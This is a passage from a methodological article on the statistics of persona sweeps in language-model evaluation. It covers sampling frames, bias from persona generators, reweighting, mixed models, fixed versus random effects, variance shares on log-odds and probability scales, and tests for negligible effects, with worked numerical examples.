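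The persona's share of the variance depends on how often each persona is sampled, as well as on how widely the personas are spread. The ADHD sweep ran its low, moderate and high personas equally often, which suits a test of control over the trait but doesn't resemble any human population. In a population where 90% of people matched the low persona, 8% the moderate one and 2% the high one, the variance between personas on the questionnaire would be about a quarter as large, going by the published averages. With everything else unchanged, the persona's share would fall from 92% to roughly 76%.

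A share of variance therefore describes a set of networks and a persona distribution together. The persona distribution is the population of personas the researcher intends the result to apply to, with the frequency of each.

### Naming the target population

Researchers often leave this population vague. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers that used synthetic personas, some for the model and some for its users. Of these papers, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. About half mentioned no attributes such as age or gender in the main text.

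The right target population depends on the question. A company that wants to know how its model behaves in use can sample from the prompts its customers have written. The company can count this population, but it must decide whether to count prompts or conversations. Counting each prompt once gives a hobbyist's chatbot the same weight as a companion app with a million users, while counting each conversation once makes the app dominate. Either population will also change as customers come and go.

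When a social scientist simulates survey respondents, the target population is a human one, such as the adults of one country. The census supplies some of the frequencies.

A safety evaluator may care about every character a user could describe. Nobody can list them all, and they have no frequencies until somebody assigns them.

### Building a sampling frame

A sampling frame is the list or procedure from which a researcher draws the sample. In a telephone survey, it might be a list of phone numbers. In a persona sweep, it is often a bank of ready-made personas, and anything missing from the bank will also be missing from the sweep.

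One way to build a sampling frame is to start from records of real people. *PERSONA* (2024) drew profiles from files of individual US census responses, added attributes from other statistics, and used a language model to fill in the few remaining fields. GPT-4 then repaired or removed inconsistent profiles. Removal needs care because it changes how common each kind of person is in the frame if some kinds are flagged as inconsistent more often than others.

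Individual records also preserve combinations of attributes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, point out that census tables usually give totals for one attribute at a time. Sampling each attribute separately may create a persona who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance.

Personas can also come from what people write. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) started with millions of posts on Reddit, Twitter and blogs. They dropped posts that were short, promotional, low-quality or judged harmful by a language model, and kept only authors with at least six posts left. The model then summarized each author in up to 100 words, citing evidence from the posts. A second check removed about 30% of the summaries, leaving more than 160,000 personas. This sampling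 frame covers people who write at length in public, in English, and the filter for harmful posts may have reduced the share of hostile people.

A third method samples combinations from a grid of attributes. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) combined 177 countries, 599 regions within them and 575 occupations, and used three language models to write a profile for each sampled combination. A fourth model checked the profiles for coherence and stereotypes, and about 95% passed. The bank holds 743,010 personas. They describe users and how those users type, so a researcher would have to adapt them before assigning them to a language model.

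Doan and colleagues sample occupation independently of country because their generators produced stereotypes, such as Swiss personas who were mostly watchmakers or software engineers. Independent sampling removes these stereotypes, but it also gives every country the same unrealistic mix of jobs. The grid is therefore useful for finding unusual combinations but unreliable for estimating how common they are.

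### What a generator model leaves out

Some of a generator model's tendencies, such as writing watchmakers, are easy to spot, but others show up only in a comparison with real people. Li and colleagues measured the effect of these tendencies by varying how much of each persona the model wrote. The simplest personas came from census data on age, sex, race and state. A second set added attributes such as income and occupation, which the model chose from fixed categories. A third set added subjective attributes such as political affiliation, and in a fourth the model wrote a free description.

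Li and colleagues generated about a million personas with six open models and used them to simulate American presidential elections. Personas based on census data came closest to the real votes, and the simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more of the persona. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played free-text personas, the Democratic candidate won every state in 2024. Using different models to write and play the personas did not remove the leftward shift. The more detailed descriptions were also more positive in tone.

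Different generators skew personas differently. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked each model to invent a person to match each one. GPT-4o made 99% of its people white and 0.12% conservative. Its population was 26% female, while GPT-3.5's was 91% female. The questionnaires came from a simulated group that was 79% female, but neither generator was given this information.

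Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give every questionnaire the maximum score for psychoticism, which in this test means roughly coldness and disregard for convention. The share of GPT-4o's personas who were progressive rose from 35% to 98%, and the share who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%. If a sweep found a difference between these personas and the original ones, it could therefore be due to psychoticism, gender or political views.

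A positive bias can also enter when a model plays the persona. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared the answers of model-generated personas with those of real people. The personas used words such as "harmony" and "support" more often than the people did, and words such as "violence" and "corruption" less often. This comparison cannot distinguish bias introduced in writing the personas from bias introduced in playing them.

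If a generator produces mostly personas who are pleasant, educated progressives, the personas' behavior will vary less than the target population's, so the persona component of the variance will be too small and the network's share too large. If the generator produces personas whose attributes are correlated, the persona component may be the right size, but the researcher won't know which attribute produced it.

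The safest remedy is to draw the important attributes from outside data and let the model write only the prose that connects them. It also helps to use several generators and check whether the variance components differ between their personas.

### Drawing and preparing the sample

The researcher then divides the frame into strata, which are groups that probably differ on the trait, and draws a set number of personas from each. A study of caution might stratify by occupation so that the sample always includes some gamblers. If gamblers make up a tenth of the frame, a simple random sample of 20 personas could easily include none.

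Within each stratum, the researcher draws personas at random and records each one's probability of selection. If a frame contains 9,000 nurses and 1,000 gamblers, and the researcher draws ten of each, a nurse has a 1 in 900 probability of selection and a gambler 1 in 100. Hand-picked personas have no selection probabilities, so there is no way to tell how many others each one represents.

Banks also contain many nearly identical personas. Researchers find them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison in *Breaking Homogeneity* to discard near-copies among newly generated personas.

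Discarding similar personas saves money but can distort how often each type appears in the sample. A frame may contain ten similar night nurses because night nurses are common in the target population. If the researcher keeps only one, that persona should get a weight of ten. Moon and colleagues also caution that personas with different descriptions may still produce similar replies.

Each persona then needs several wordings. Batzner and colleagues describe formats that range from "I am a woman" and "You are politically conservative" to a table of survey attributes, and the same persona can be written in all of them. Schwager and colleagues' results are a reason to vary the task instruction and the answer symbols as well.

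The last step before the main sweep is to check that the model adopts the persona at all. Amidei and colleagues gave the finished personas the personality questionnaire and compared the new answers with the originals. The check should use different questions from the sweep.

It is better to keep the personas that fail, report the failures, and show the results with and without those personas. A network that cannot play a hostile character differs from one that can, and the results should reflect that difference. Dropping the persona from one network only would also break the crossed design.

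### Reweighting to the target

A stratified sample contains too many personas from the small strata. Weighting each persona by one divided by its chance of selection corrects for this.

In the table of the nurse and the gambler, network A scored 8 for caution as the nurse and 2 as the gambler, while network B scored 8 and 6. Suppose all nurses score alike, all gamblers score alike, and the frame of 9,000 nurses and 1,000 gamblers matches the target population. Each nurse in the sample represents 900 personas and each gambler represents 100. Dividing both numbers by their average, 500, gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2.

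With ten personas of each kind, network A's weighted average is (10 × 1.8 × 8 + 10 × 0.2 × 2)/20 = 7.4. The table treats the two networks and the two kinds of persona as the whole population and leaves out noise.

| | Sample as drawn | Reweighted to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average of network A | 5 | 7.4 |
| Average of network B | 7 | 7.8 |
| Network variance | 1 (17%) | 0.04 (2%) |
| Persona variance | 4 (67%) | 1.44 (78%) |
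| Interaction variance | 1 (17%) | 0.36 (20%) |

These networks differ only when they play gamblers, so the difference between their averages nearly disappears in a population with few gamblers. An analyst who ignored the weights would report a network share of 17%, which is correct for a population where half the personas are gamblers.

Unequal weights reduce precision. The number of equally weighted personas that would give the same precision is commonly approximated by the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 400/32.8, so the 20 weighted personas give about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones. Weights also can't correct for a stratum that is missing from the sample, because it has no personas to weight.

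Hu and colleagues extended this idea to traits that vary continuously. They had a language model answer a personality inventory as each persona and compared the answers with those of a million people. A persona gets a ratio of 3 if its pattern of answers is three times as common among the people as among the personas. They kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios. They then matched the remaining personas' answers to the human answers so that the total mismatch was as small as possible, and gave personas with a small mismatch a higher chance of selection.

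The method addresses a mismatch between the personalities that persona banks produce and those of humans. Hu and colleagues tested six public persona banks with Qwen2.5-72B and measured the distance between the resulting distribution of personalities and the human one, where 0 is a perfect match. The banks scored between 0.26 and 0.34. Without any persona, the model scored between 0.37 and 0.41, so the banks reduced the distance, but most of it remained.

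This method should be used with caution in a persona sweep, because the weights come from a network's own answers. Another network might answer differently as the same persona and so need different weights. Giving each network its own weights would push all their weighted answers towards the same human distribution and hide differences the sweep is supposed to measure. The weights should therefore come from attributes in the persona descriptions, or at least be the same for every network.

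### Matching frequencies or covering the range

To estimate a share of variance, researchers need personas in the proportions found in the target population. If they are looking for exceptions, such as a persona under which a model gives dangerous advice, they need personas from the whole range, including kinds that are rare in the population. One sample rarely serves both purposes well unless the analysis weights the personas.

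If persona effects follow a bell curve in the target population and a researcher spaces the personas evenly from three standard deviations below the mean to three above, the variance of the persona effects in the sample will be three times the population's. This is because the variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, and a width of six standard deviations gives 36/12 = 3. In the worked example, the persona component would rise from 111.1 to 333.3, and the network's share would fall from 24% to 15%.

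*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tests companion chatbots with simulated users based on real conversations. A disproportionate share of those conversations came from young women or were about romantic partners. Liu, Chai and colleagues deliberately rebalanced the material across 17 kinds of scenario and, within each, across gender and attachment style. The benchmark can therefore reveal that a chatbot handles grief badly even though grief is a less common topic, but its average score does not describe performance on the average conversation in the original data.

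"Diverse" can also mean two different things. Moon and colleagues distinguish space-filling sets, in which every persona in the bank has a similar one in the sample, from frontier sets, whose personas are chosen to be as far from each other as possible. In their experiment, the space-filling selection had a close neighbor for 90% of the bank, while the frontier selection had one for only 0.5% by the same standard of closeness. Frontier personas may be good for eliciting unusual replies, but they provide little evidence about ordinary ones.

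Selection can't supply personas that the bank lacks either. Moon and colleagues divided the space of descriptions into 1,024 cells and found that their existing bank occupied 62.3% of them. Generating new personas with a method that gives each reachable cell an equal chance raised the figure to 96.5%.

### Persona Generators and the case for coverage

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that coverage should be the primary goal of persona sampling. A sample that matches the average user tells a developer little about the rare users who cause serious failures, because they are so few that leaving them out barely affects the match. Asking a language model for "diverse personas" still produces personas that cluster around agreeable stereotypes.

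To address this, they improve the program that writes the personas. The program receives a situation, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and two or three axes along which people might differ. It first assigns each person a rough position on the axes, then expands each position into a full description.

A system called AlphaEvolve searched for better versions of this program over 500 rounds. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed changes to the code, and the new program wrote 25 personas for each of several questionnaires. Gemma 3 27B then answered the questionnaires as each persona. Six measures scored how well the answers filled the space, including the size of the largest empty region and the distance between the two most similar personas. AlphaEvolve kept the programs with the best scores for further changes.

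Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 personas from the best program with 1,000 real people on a standard Big Five questionnaire. In the table, "in support" is the share of personas whose answers fell within the range of the human data, and "coverage" is the share of the human distribution that the personas spanned. The last column measures how much the two distributions differ, and is 0 when they are identical.

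| Source of personas | In support | Coverage | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Prompt asking for diversity | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron, a bank based on US demographics | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Concordia, which invents formative memories | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| A name only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved generator covered more of the human range and matched the human frequencies better, even though nobody designed it to match them. Paglieri and colleagues take this as evidence that the two goals do not conflict. Some of the improvement carried over to free text. After a simulated car crash, personas from the other sources stayed polite to the driver who had hit them, while some of the evolved ones got angry.

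The result may depend partly on the model as well as the personas. If a model biases every character towards agreeable answers, more extreme descriptions will offset the bias and bring the spread of answers closer to the human one, even if the descriptions do not resemble real people. With a less biased model, the same descriptions might produce too wide a spread. The evolved program kept its diversity when two other models replaced Gemma, but that test did not involve human data. The human answers were not used to evolve the program, although the Big Five questionnaire was one of four examples that guided the writing of the training questionnaires.

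Paglieri and colleagues add that a set of personas that covers everything can be resampled to match any target. This is the strongest practical reason to start with coverage, because a set built to match one target cannot be resampled to cover everything. Resampling works only for regions that contain at least one persona, however, and in this test over a third of the human distribution fell in regions with none. Language models also proposed most of the axes and all of the changes to the code, and Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that the tendencies of the model proposing the changes bias the search.

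### Choosing personas by their measured behavior

Another way to get a varied set is to test many personas and keep those that behave differently from one another. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026) ran 15 personas and the default assistant on 500 tasks with Gemma-3-27B, offering two tasks at a time and recording which one the model chose. They used these choices to calculate how much each persona valued each task. They then grouped personas with similar preferences and took one from each group, treating personas whose preferences correlated above 0.75 as redundant.

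They separately measured another persona, Aura, which claims to have subjective experience. Its preferences correlated at 0.79 with those of a poet persona, so they used Aura to represent the poet's group. The final six personas were Aura, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and a sadistic character named Damien Kross.

Choosing six dissimilar personas made sense for their purpose. They wanted to know whether an internal signal of preference found under one persona also works under others, and similar personas would have made that test too easy. They did not use the six to estimate a share of variance, and such an estimate would be misleading.

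Suppose that, of 15 personas, two average 40 on some trait, eleven average 60 and two average 80. The variance of the 15 averages is 1600/14 = 114. Choosing one persona from each group leaves 40, 60 and 80, whose variance is 800/2 = 400. The persona component more than triples because the selection removes ten of the eleven personas at the mean.

Chance makes this worse if the researcher calculates the components from the same scores used for the selection, since some personas will look distinctive only by luck. Using fresh replies removes that part of the problem, and Gilg and colleagues did measure their final personas again on 6,000 tasks. But the sample still lacks the personas that the selection left out.

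Weighting each chosen persona by the size of its group recovers the variance of the full list. With weights of 2, 11 and 2, the variance of the three chosen personas is (2 × 400 + 2 × 400)/15 = 107, exactly what the same formula gives for all 15. The match is exact here because the personas within each group are identical. The weighted variance still describes only the original 15 personas, which someone had to choose. Since the groups came from a single network, personas that were redundant there might behave differently in another.

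### Whether personas have a population at all

One may object that survey terms don't apply here because personas have no definite population. The adults in a country can be counted, but the characters a user could describe cannot. Giving every character an equal chance of selection also has no clear meaning, because the result depends on how the list divides them. A list with forty medical specialties and one kind of farmer will produce far more doctors than farmers, and merging the specialties will change that mix. On this view, the persona's share of the variance is an artifact of how the list was written.

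The objection holds for describable characters in general, but it is weaker for a company's customer prompts or a country's adults, where the frequencies exist whether or not the researcher knows them. Even an arbitrary distribution gives a claim that others can test, if the researcher states the distribution. Another team can draw new personas from the same frame by the same procedure and check whether the variance components are similar, allowing for the wide margins of error that come with a small sample of personas.

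Reporting results under several persona distributions is more useful still, because it shows which conclusions depend on the choice of distribution. In the nurse and gambler example, the network's share of the variance was 17% with equal numbers of each and 2% with nine nurses to every gambler. It would be 64% with nine gamblers to every nurse. Any claim from these data that the network explains little or much of the variance should therefore name the mixture.

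Some conclusions don't depend on the exact mix of personas. Network B is as cautious as network A when both play the nurse and more cautious when both play the gambler, so its average caution is higher in every mixture that includes a gambler. If researchers publish each persona's scores and its probability of selection, readers can apply their own weights and check such conclusions for the population they care about.

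## Whether the data and the statistical model can support the split

Weights and sampling frames determine which personas a result applies to, but the variance components must still be estimated from the scores. The mean-square formulas require a balanced table, with the same number of replies in every cell, and real sweeps often lose cells. Suppose a provider's safety filter blocks every reply that network A gives as the gambler in the nurse and gambler table. Network A's raw average then rises from 5 to 8, above network B's 7, so A wrongly appears to be the more cautious network.

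### Mixed models for unbalanced sweeps

A mixed model copes better with such gaps because it fits all the replies at once. For a sweep with one task and one wording, the model for reply k from network i playing persona j is:

score(i, j, k) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + c(i, j) + e(i, j, k)

Here μ is the grand mean, a(i) the network effect, b(j) the persona effect, c(i, j) the effect of their combination, and e(i, j, k) the noise. The effects are the same as before, but the mixed model also assumes that each set of effects comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The variance of that distribution is the component to estimate. Effects treated this way are called random. A fixed effect is a separate number for each level, such as one average for each named network, with no assumed distribution. A mixed model has both kinds, and μ counts as fixed.

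The formula for this model in lme4, a widely used R package, is `score ~ 1 + (1 | network) + (1 | persona) + (1 | network:persona)`. The last term is easy to leave out, and the ADHD sweep's model omits it.

When network A's gambler scores are missing, a model without the combination term estimates them from the other cells. Both networks score 8 as the nurse, and network B scores 2 points lower as the gambler, so the model predicts the same drop for network A. This gives network A an average of 7, the same as network B's. That is closer to the true average of 5 than the raw average of 8 was, but no model can recover an interaction from a cell without data. The error is likely to be worse when replies are missing because of their scores, for example when a filter blocks the most reckless ones.

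Mixed models also discount poorly measured personas. In the worked example on deference, V(persona) was 111.1. An average over three networks with five replies each has an error variance of 22.2, so the model keeps 111.1/(111.1 + 22.2) = 83% of the persona's distance from the mean, and a persona 10 points above average gets an estimated effect of 8.3. Had that persona given a single reply on a single network, the error variance would be 146.7, and the estimated effect would shrink to 4.3. (Both figures take the grand mean and the network effects as known.)

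### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation

Maximum likelihood picks the variances that make the observed scores most probable. Its estimates are too small on average, because it measures the spread around an estimated mean as if that were the true mean. For example, the squared distances of the three network averages (50, 60 and 70) from their mean of 60 sum to 200. If the averages contain no error, maximum likelihood divides that sum by three and estimates the variance between networks as 66.7.

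Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects this by setting aside the part of the data that determines the fixed effects, here the grand mean, and fitting the variances to the differences that remain. Three averages contain two independent differences, so REML gives 200/2 = 100. The correction matters most when a factor has few levels. On a balanced table, REML gives the same estimates as the mean-square method unless one of the mean-square estimates is negative.

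A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for each variance, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. Stanford AIMS Lab contrasts this with empirical Bayes, which keeps only the single best-supported value. The full posterior is useful in a small sweep because it shows how much uncertainty about each variance remains.

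In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, for example, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompting techniques. They then decomposed the squared difference between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned.

| Source | Median share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7% | 2–18% |
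| Aspect of teaching | 8% | 1–62% |
| Prompting technique | 2% | 0–58% |

Hardy and Kim conclude from the medians that choosing a different model or prompt is a weak remedy. The interval for the prompt's share of the variance extends above one half, so it doesn't support that conclusion for prompts. They interpret the interval's long upper tail as a sign that prompts occasionally cause large errors. But the tail describes uncertainty about a variance, and estimating that variance from a small number of prompts would produce a long tail however the prompts behaved. The interval for the 16 models is much narrower.

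### Are the personas a sample?

The choice between fixed and random effects has been controversial since Clark (1973) published *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Psychologists at the time would compare, for example, how fast people read two classes of words, and test the difference against the variation between people. A significant result meant that new people would probably show the same difference on the same words, but the papers made claims about the whole classes, which the test did not support. Clark argued that researchers who want to generalize to a language must treat the words they test as a sample, as they do the people.

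Personas pose the same problem. In the worked example, network N1 averaged 50 for deference and N2 averaged 60, over the same four personas with five replies each. How certain that 10-point difference is depends on how the analyst treats the personas:

| The claim concerns | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These four personas | 3.2 | 3.6 to 16.4 |
| The population they represent | 5.8 | −4.1 to 24.1 |

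The second row adds the interaction to the error, and its interval includes zero. A company that deploys exactly these four personas can use the first row, but a claim that N2 is more deferential "across personas" has to be based on the second row.

In their comments on Clark's paper, Wike and Church (1976) reasonably objected that researchers rarely choose the words in their experiments at random, so a test that treats the words as a random sample usually rests on a false assumption. Such a test also makes real effects harder to detect. The same objection applies to most persona sweeps, because somebody wrote or picked the personas by hand.

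Yarkoni (2022), in *The Generalizability Crisis*, extended Clark's argument to tasks, experimenters, laboratories and everything else a study holds constant. One of his examples is a large, multi-laboratory replication of the finding that describing a robber's face makes witnesses worse at recognizing it. Every participant watched the same video. Yarkoni showed how quickly the interval around the effect widens once the analysis allows for variation between videos, which a study with one video cannot measure. A persona sweep that uses one wording or one questionnaire has the same weakness.

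Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2022) reply in *There Is No Generalizability Crisis* that nobody can define the universe of ways to test a psychological idea, so nobody can sample from it. In their view, established approaches, such as trying to refute a theory's predictions, already let researchers judge how far a finding generalizes.

Both sides have a point about personas, and whose point applies depends on the sampling frame. If the researcher drew personas at random from a stated bank, random persona effects are the natural choice for claims about that bank. For hand-picked personas, using random effects rests on a judgment that other personas could take their place. In either case, researchers can use the critics' alternative, which is to predict which network will be more deferential under new personas and then run those personas.

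### When there are only a few networks

Sweeps usually include fewer networks than personas, and the networks are rarely sampled from a larger population. With three networks, treating the network effect as random can give absurd results. Even if the network averages contained no error, an estimated V(network) of 83.3 would have a 95% interval from about 23 to 3,300. The upper limit is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100, where the largest possible variance is 2,500, with half the networks at each end.

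A sample of related networks also provides less information about networks in general than an equally large sample of unrelated ones. Singh and colleagues tested two networks from each of four companies, and the two from the same company often behaved alike. On a scale from 0 to 3 for encouraging emotional dependence and similar behavior, the two OpenAI networks averaged 0.39 and 0.40, and the two Google networks averaged 0.80 and 0.82.

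It is usually better to treat a few named networks as fixed and keep the personas and the interaction random. The researcher can then report that N3 is 20 points more deferential than N1, with an interval from 5.9 to 34.1, for the population of personas. Treating the networks as fixed gives no estimate of V(network) for networks in general. The researcher can still compute a share for the network, but it describes the spread among these three, so the sum of their squared distances from their mean is divided by three instead of two. In the worked example, this lowers the network's share from 24% to 18% on the same data.

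### Too few levels to estimate a variance

The number of levels limits a variance estimate, however many replies stand behind it. Suppose the persona averages contain no error at all and persona effects follow a normal distribution. The 95% interval for V(persona) then depends only on the number of personas. It comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes how much the variance of a sample fluctuates:

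| Personas | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 × the estimate | 40 × the estimate |
| 4 | 0.3 × | 14 × |
| 10 | 0.5 × | 3.3 × |
| 20 | 0.6 × | 2.1 × |
| 50 | 0.7 × | 1.6 × |

The upper limits are so high because a few personas can easily resemble each other by chance, even if the population they were drawn from varies widely.

Analyses of language models often include random effects with this few levels. *The Personality Illusion* fitted random effects for its three system prompts and three temperatures (settings that control how random the replies are). Such terms can absorb nuisance differences between conditions, but an estimate of their variance would mean very little. The researchers also chose the temperatures deliberately, so it is hard to say what population they represent.

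### Fitted R-squared counts chance as explanation

Some studies report the fitted R-squared of a regression on persona instead of variance components, but this R-squared includes chance variation. Even if personas had no effect, a regression with k personas and N independent rows would explain, on average, (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance.

Roytburg and Ippolito's runs with four networks provided 838 rows and used 43 personas. Chance alone would give the persona an R-squared of about 42/837 = 5.0%, and the fitted value was 5.6%. Nearly all of the persona's apparent share could therefore be estimation error, which fits with its negative cross-validated value. The 5.0% is only a rough guide because rows from the same run are not independent. For the network, chance would give 3/837 = 0.4%, and the fitted value was 31.7%.

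Adjusted R-squared approximately corrects for this inflation and would put the persona's share of the variance at 0.6%. A mixed model corrects for it by separating the expected error from the persona variance. Neither correction makes the estimate precise, so 0.6% is weak evidence that the personas had no effect on comments.

### Variance estimates that come out at zero

When the mean-square formula would give a negative persona variance, REML software reports exactly zero. In small sweeps this often happens even when personas do make a difference, and readers can easily mistake the zero for a finding that they don't.

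The worked example has three networks, four personas and five replies per cell. With the interaction and noise as estimated there, suppose the true V(persona) is 10, which means a typical persona shifts deference by about three points. About 41% of such sweeps would then give an estimated persona variance of zero. If the true V(persona) were 111.1, a third of the total, about 8% still would. Using 50 personas with a true variance of 10 would also reduce the share to about 8%.

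The usual likelihood-ratio test compares the fit of the model with and without the persona variance. Standard tables for this test apply when the estimate could fall on either side of zero, but a variance cannot be negative. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the correct reference distribution is an equal mixture of two chi-square distributions, one of which is always zero. Using the mixture halves the p-value. A test statistic of 3.0 gives p = 0.083 from the standard table and 0.042 from the mixture, so an analyst who used the standard table would miss an effect at the usual 5% threshold.

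### Yes/no scores and the choice of scale

Safety sweeps often score replies yes or no, for example on whether they comply with a dangerous request. Mixed models for such scores usually work in log odds, where effects can be added without pushing a probability above 1 or below 0. The same data give different shares of variance on the log-odds and probability scales, and the difference becomes very large when the behavior is rare.

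An invented case shows this. There are two networks and two personas. One network raises the log odds of a "yes" by 0.5 and the other lowers them by 0.5. One persona raises the log odds by 1 and the other lowers them by 1. There is no interaction. The overall rate of "yes" is 50% in the first version and 1% in the second, which gives these probabilities:

| Network | Persona | Overall rate 50% | Overall rate 1% |
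|---|---|---|---|
| Raises | Raises | 82% | 2.6% |
| Lowers | Raises | 62% | 1.0% |
| Raises | Lowers | 38% | 0.35% |
| Lowers | Lowers | 18% | 0.13% |

On the log-odds scale, the network variance is 0.5² = 0.25 and the persona variance is 1² = 1. By convention, the noise has the variance of the logistic distribution, π²/3 ≈ 3.29. On the probability scale, the effects are differences between average probabilities, and the noise variance is the average of P × (1 − P) over all cells, where P is the probability of a "yes" in a cell.

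| Share of variance | Log odds, either rate | Probability, rate 50% | Probability, rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5.5% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Persona | 22% | 19% | 0.6% |
| Interaction | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Noise | 72% | 77% | 99% |

At an overall rate of 50%, the two scales roughly agree. At 1%, the persona's share of the variance is 22% on one scale but 0.6% on the probability scale, even though the riskier persona produces a "yes" about seven times as often as the safer one. Nearly all the variance on the probability scale is noise because each reply is either "yes" or "no", and almost always "no".

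There is also an interaction on the probability scale that did not exist in log odds. Switching to the riskier network adds 1.6 percentage points under the riskier persona and only 0.2 points under the safer one. Estimating how many harmful replies a product will produce requires those differences in percentage points. To find out whether a persona multiplies the risk equally in every network, researchers should look at the log odds, or simply at the ratios. If a paper reports one share without naming the scale, readers can't tell which question it answers.

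Ratings on a short scale have a milder version of this problem. In *CoMPASS*, one of the two judge models gave a zero to 52% of turns and the other to 9%. They ranked the eight networks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the highest-scoring network averaged 7.1 times as much as the lowest under the first judge and only 2.4 times under the second. Variance shares can change with the judge in the same way, and the published shares use only the first judge. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a model that gives each judge its own thresholds between the ratings, which separates a judge's tendency to avoid zeros from its assessment of the replies.

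### A persona effect tangled with wording

Some problems come from the design, and no estimation method can fix them. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* has such a problem, although its analysis is otherwise unusually thorough. Two models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 customer voices that combined age, place, education and social status. The deciding system, Jev, then estimated the probability of a monetary remedy for each text under six orderings of the answer options.

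The design crosses four factors (complaint, persona, rewriting model and option order), with one score for every combination. The study fitted a random effect for each factor and every interaction. Only one estimate was negative, at about −0.00000001, so replacing it with zero made no difference.

The interaction between complaint, persona and rewriting model accounts for 38.9% of the variance within complaints, but it cannot be separated from chance differences between rewrites, because each model wrote only one version for each complaint and persona. Suppose one model's rewrite of a complaint in the voice of an older rural graduate gets an unusually generous decision. The cause may be the way that model writes the voice for that complaint, or it may be a persuasive phrase that a second rewrite in the same voice would lack.

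The persona's full share could therefore be anywhere from the 1.6% that both rewriting models shared to roughly 40%. The study's interpretation of the 38.9% as mostly paraphrase is plausible, but comparing rewrites by different models does not settle it. Two such rewrites of a complaint led to decisions that differed by an average distance of 0.091 when the persona was the same and 0.092 when it was different. A persona effect peculiar to one rewriting model would increase both distances alike, so the comparison detects only the effects that the two models share.

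A second rewrite of each version would have distinguished the two explanations. For 100 of the complaints, this would have taken 7,200 rewrites on top of the study's 72,000. Researchers who run persona sweeps on a language model face the same choice whenever they write only one description of each persona.

The published intervals also cover less uncertainty than they appear to. The share for systematic differences between the rewriting models is 47%, with an interval from 42 to 52%. The study computed this interval by resampling the complaints while keeping the same two models, so it shows how the share might vary with other complaints but gives almost no information about a third rewriting model.

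### Showing that an effect is negligible

To show that personas do not matter, and so that a result from one persona holds for all, a researcher needs to state in advance the largest effect that would be negligible, then show that the true effect is probably smaller. A non-significant test is not enough, because a small sweep can miss a large effect.

Singh and colleagues set such a limit before collecting their data. They would call the simulated user's character negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. Their REML fit to 7,516 scored turns attributed 3.1% of the random-effect variance to the character, 18.0% to the conversation and 78.9% to the residual.

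The character accounted for only 3.1% of the variance but failed the test, which limits the ratio of its standard deviation to the residual standard deviation to 0.15. The ratio was 0.198 for the overall score and 0.237 to 0.258 for the three narrower scores that make it up. When squared, the limit is 2.25% of the residual variance, and the character's variance for the overall score was 3.9%. Singh and colleagues therefore report a minor component and do not claim that the character makes no difference.

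Four characters are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. Each character's average covers 200 conversations and so contains little noise, which means the confidence interval for four levels applies almost directly. The ratio could plausibly lie between 0.11 and 0.74, on either side of the 0.15 limit, and the share between 1% and 31%. The whole interval would have fallen below the limit only if the estimated ratio had been about 0.04 or lower, whereas with 50 characters an estimate of 0.12 would have been low enough.

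The 3.1% is a share of only the variance that remains after the fixed effects, network and type of emotional pressure, which account for 42.8% of the total. As a share of the total variance, character accounts for about 1.8%. The model also has no term for the combination of character and network. If one network encouraged the widower and another encouraged the student, the difference would count as variation between conversations, in the 18.0% and not in the 3.1%. There were five conversations for every combination of network, character and type of pressure, which is enough to add that term.

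*Same Facts, Different Remedy* tested for negligible effects in percentage points, with one point as the limit for a negligible gap. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 0.47 points more often to complaints in a college-educated style than to those in a high-school style, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.83, so the difference is probably real and probably below the limit. The paper discloses that this limit was set after the main results were seen. When 3,000 complaints were pooled, the largest gap, between high and low social status, was 0.84 points, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.11 that crosses the limit.

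Whether a gap is small also depends on what it is compared with. Monetary remedies are uncommon, so with that 0.84-point gap, the low-status style received them 8% less often in relative terms. Small average gaps can also hide many individual differences. On the 1,000 complaints, GPT-4o-mini made different monetary decisions for two styles of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, but these differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the averages.

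### What a sweep should report

- the population of personas the result applies to, and which factors the analysis treats as fixed and which as random
- the number of networks, personas, wordings and tasks, the number of replies in each cell, and the reason for any missing cells
- the full formula of the model, with the interactions it omits and the terms the design cannot separate
- each variance component in the units of the score, with an interval that reflects the number of personas and networks
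- what the denominator of each share includes, and how many levels stand behind any R-squared
- estimates of zero, and negative estimates before any replacement
- for yes/no scores, the overall rate and the scale of the shares, with the probability in each cell
- the limit for a negligible effect, the reason for choosing it, and whether the choice came before the results
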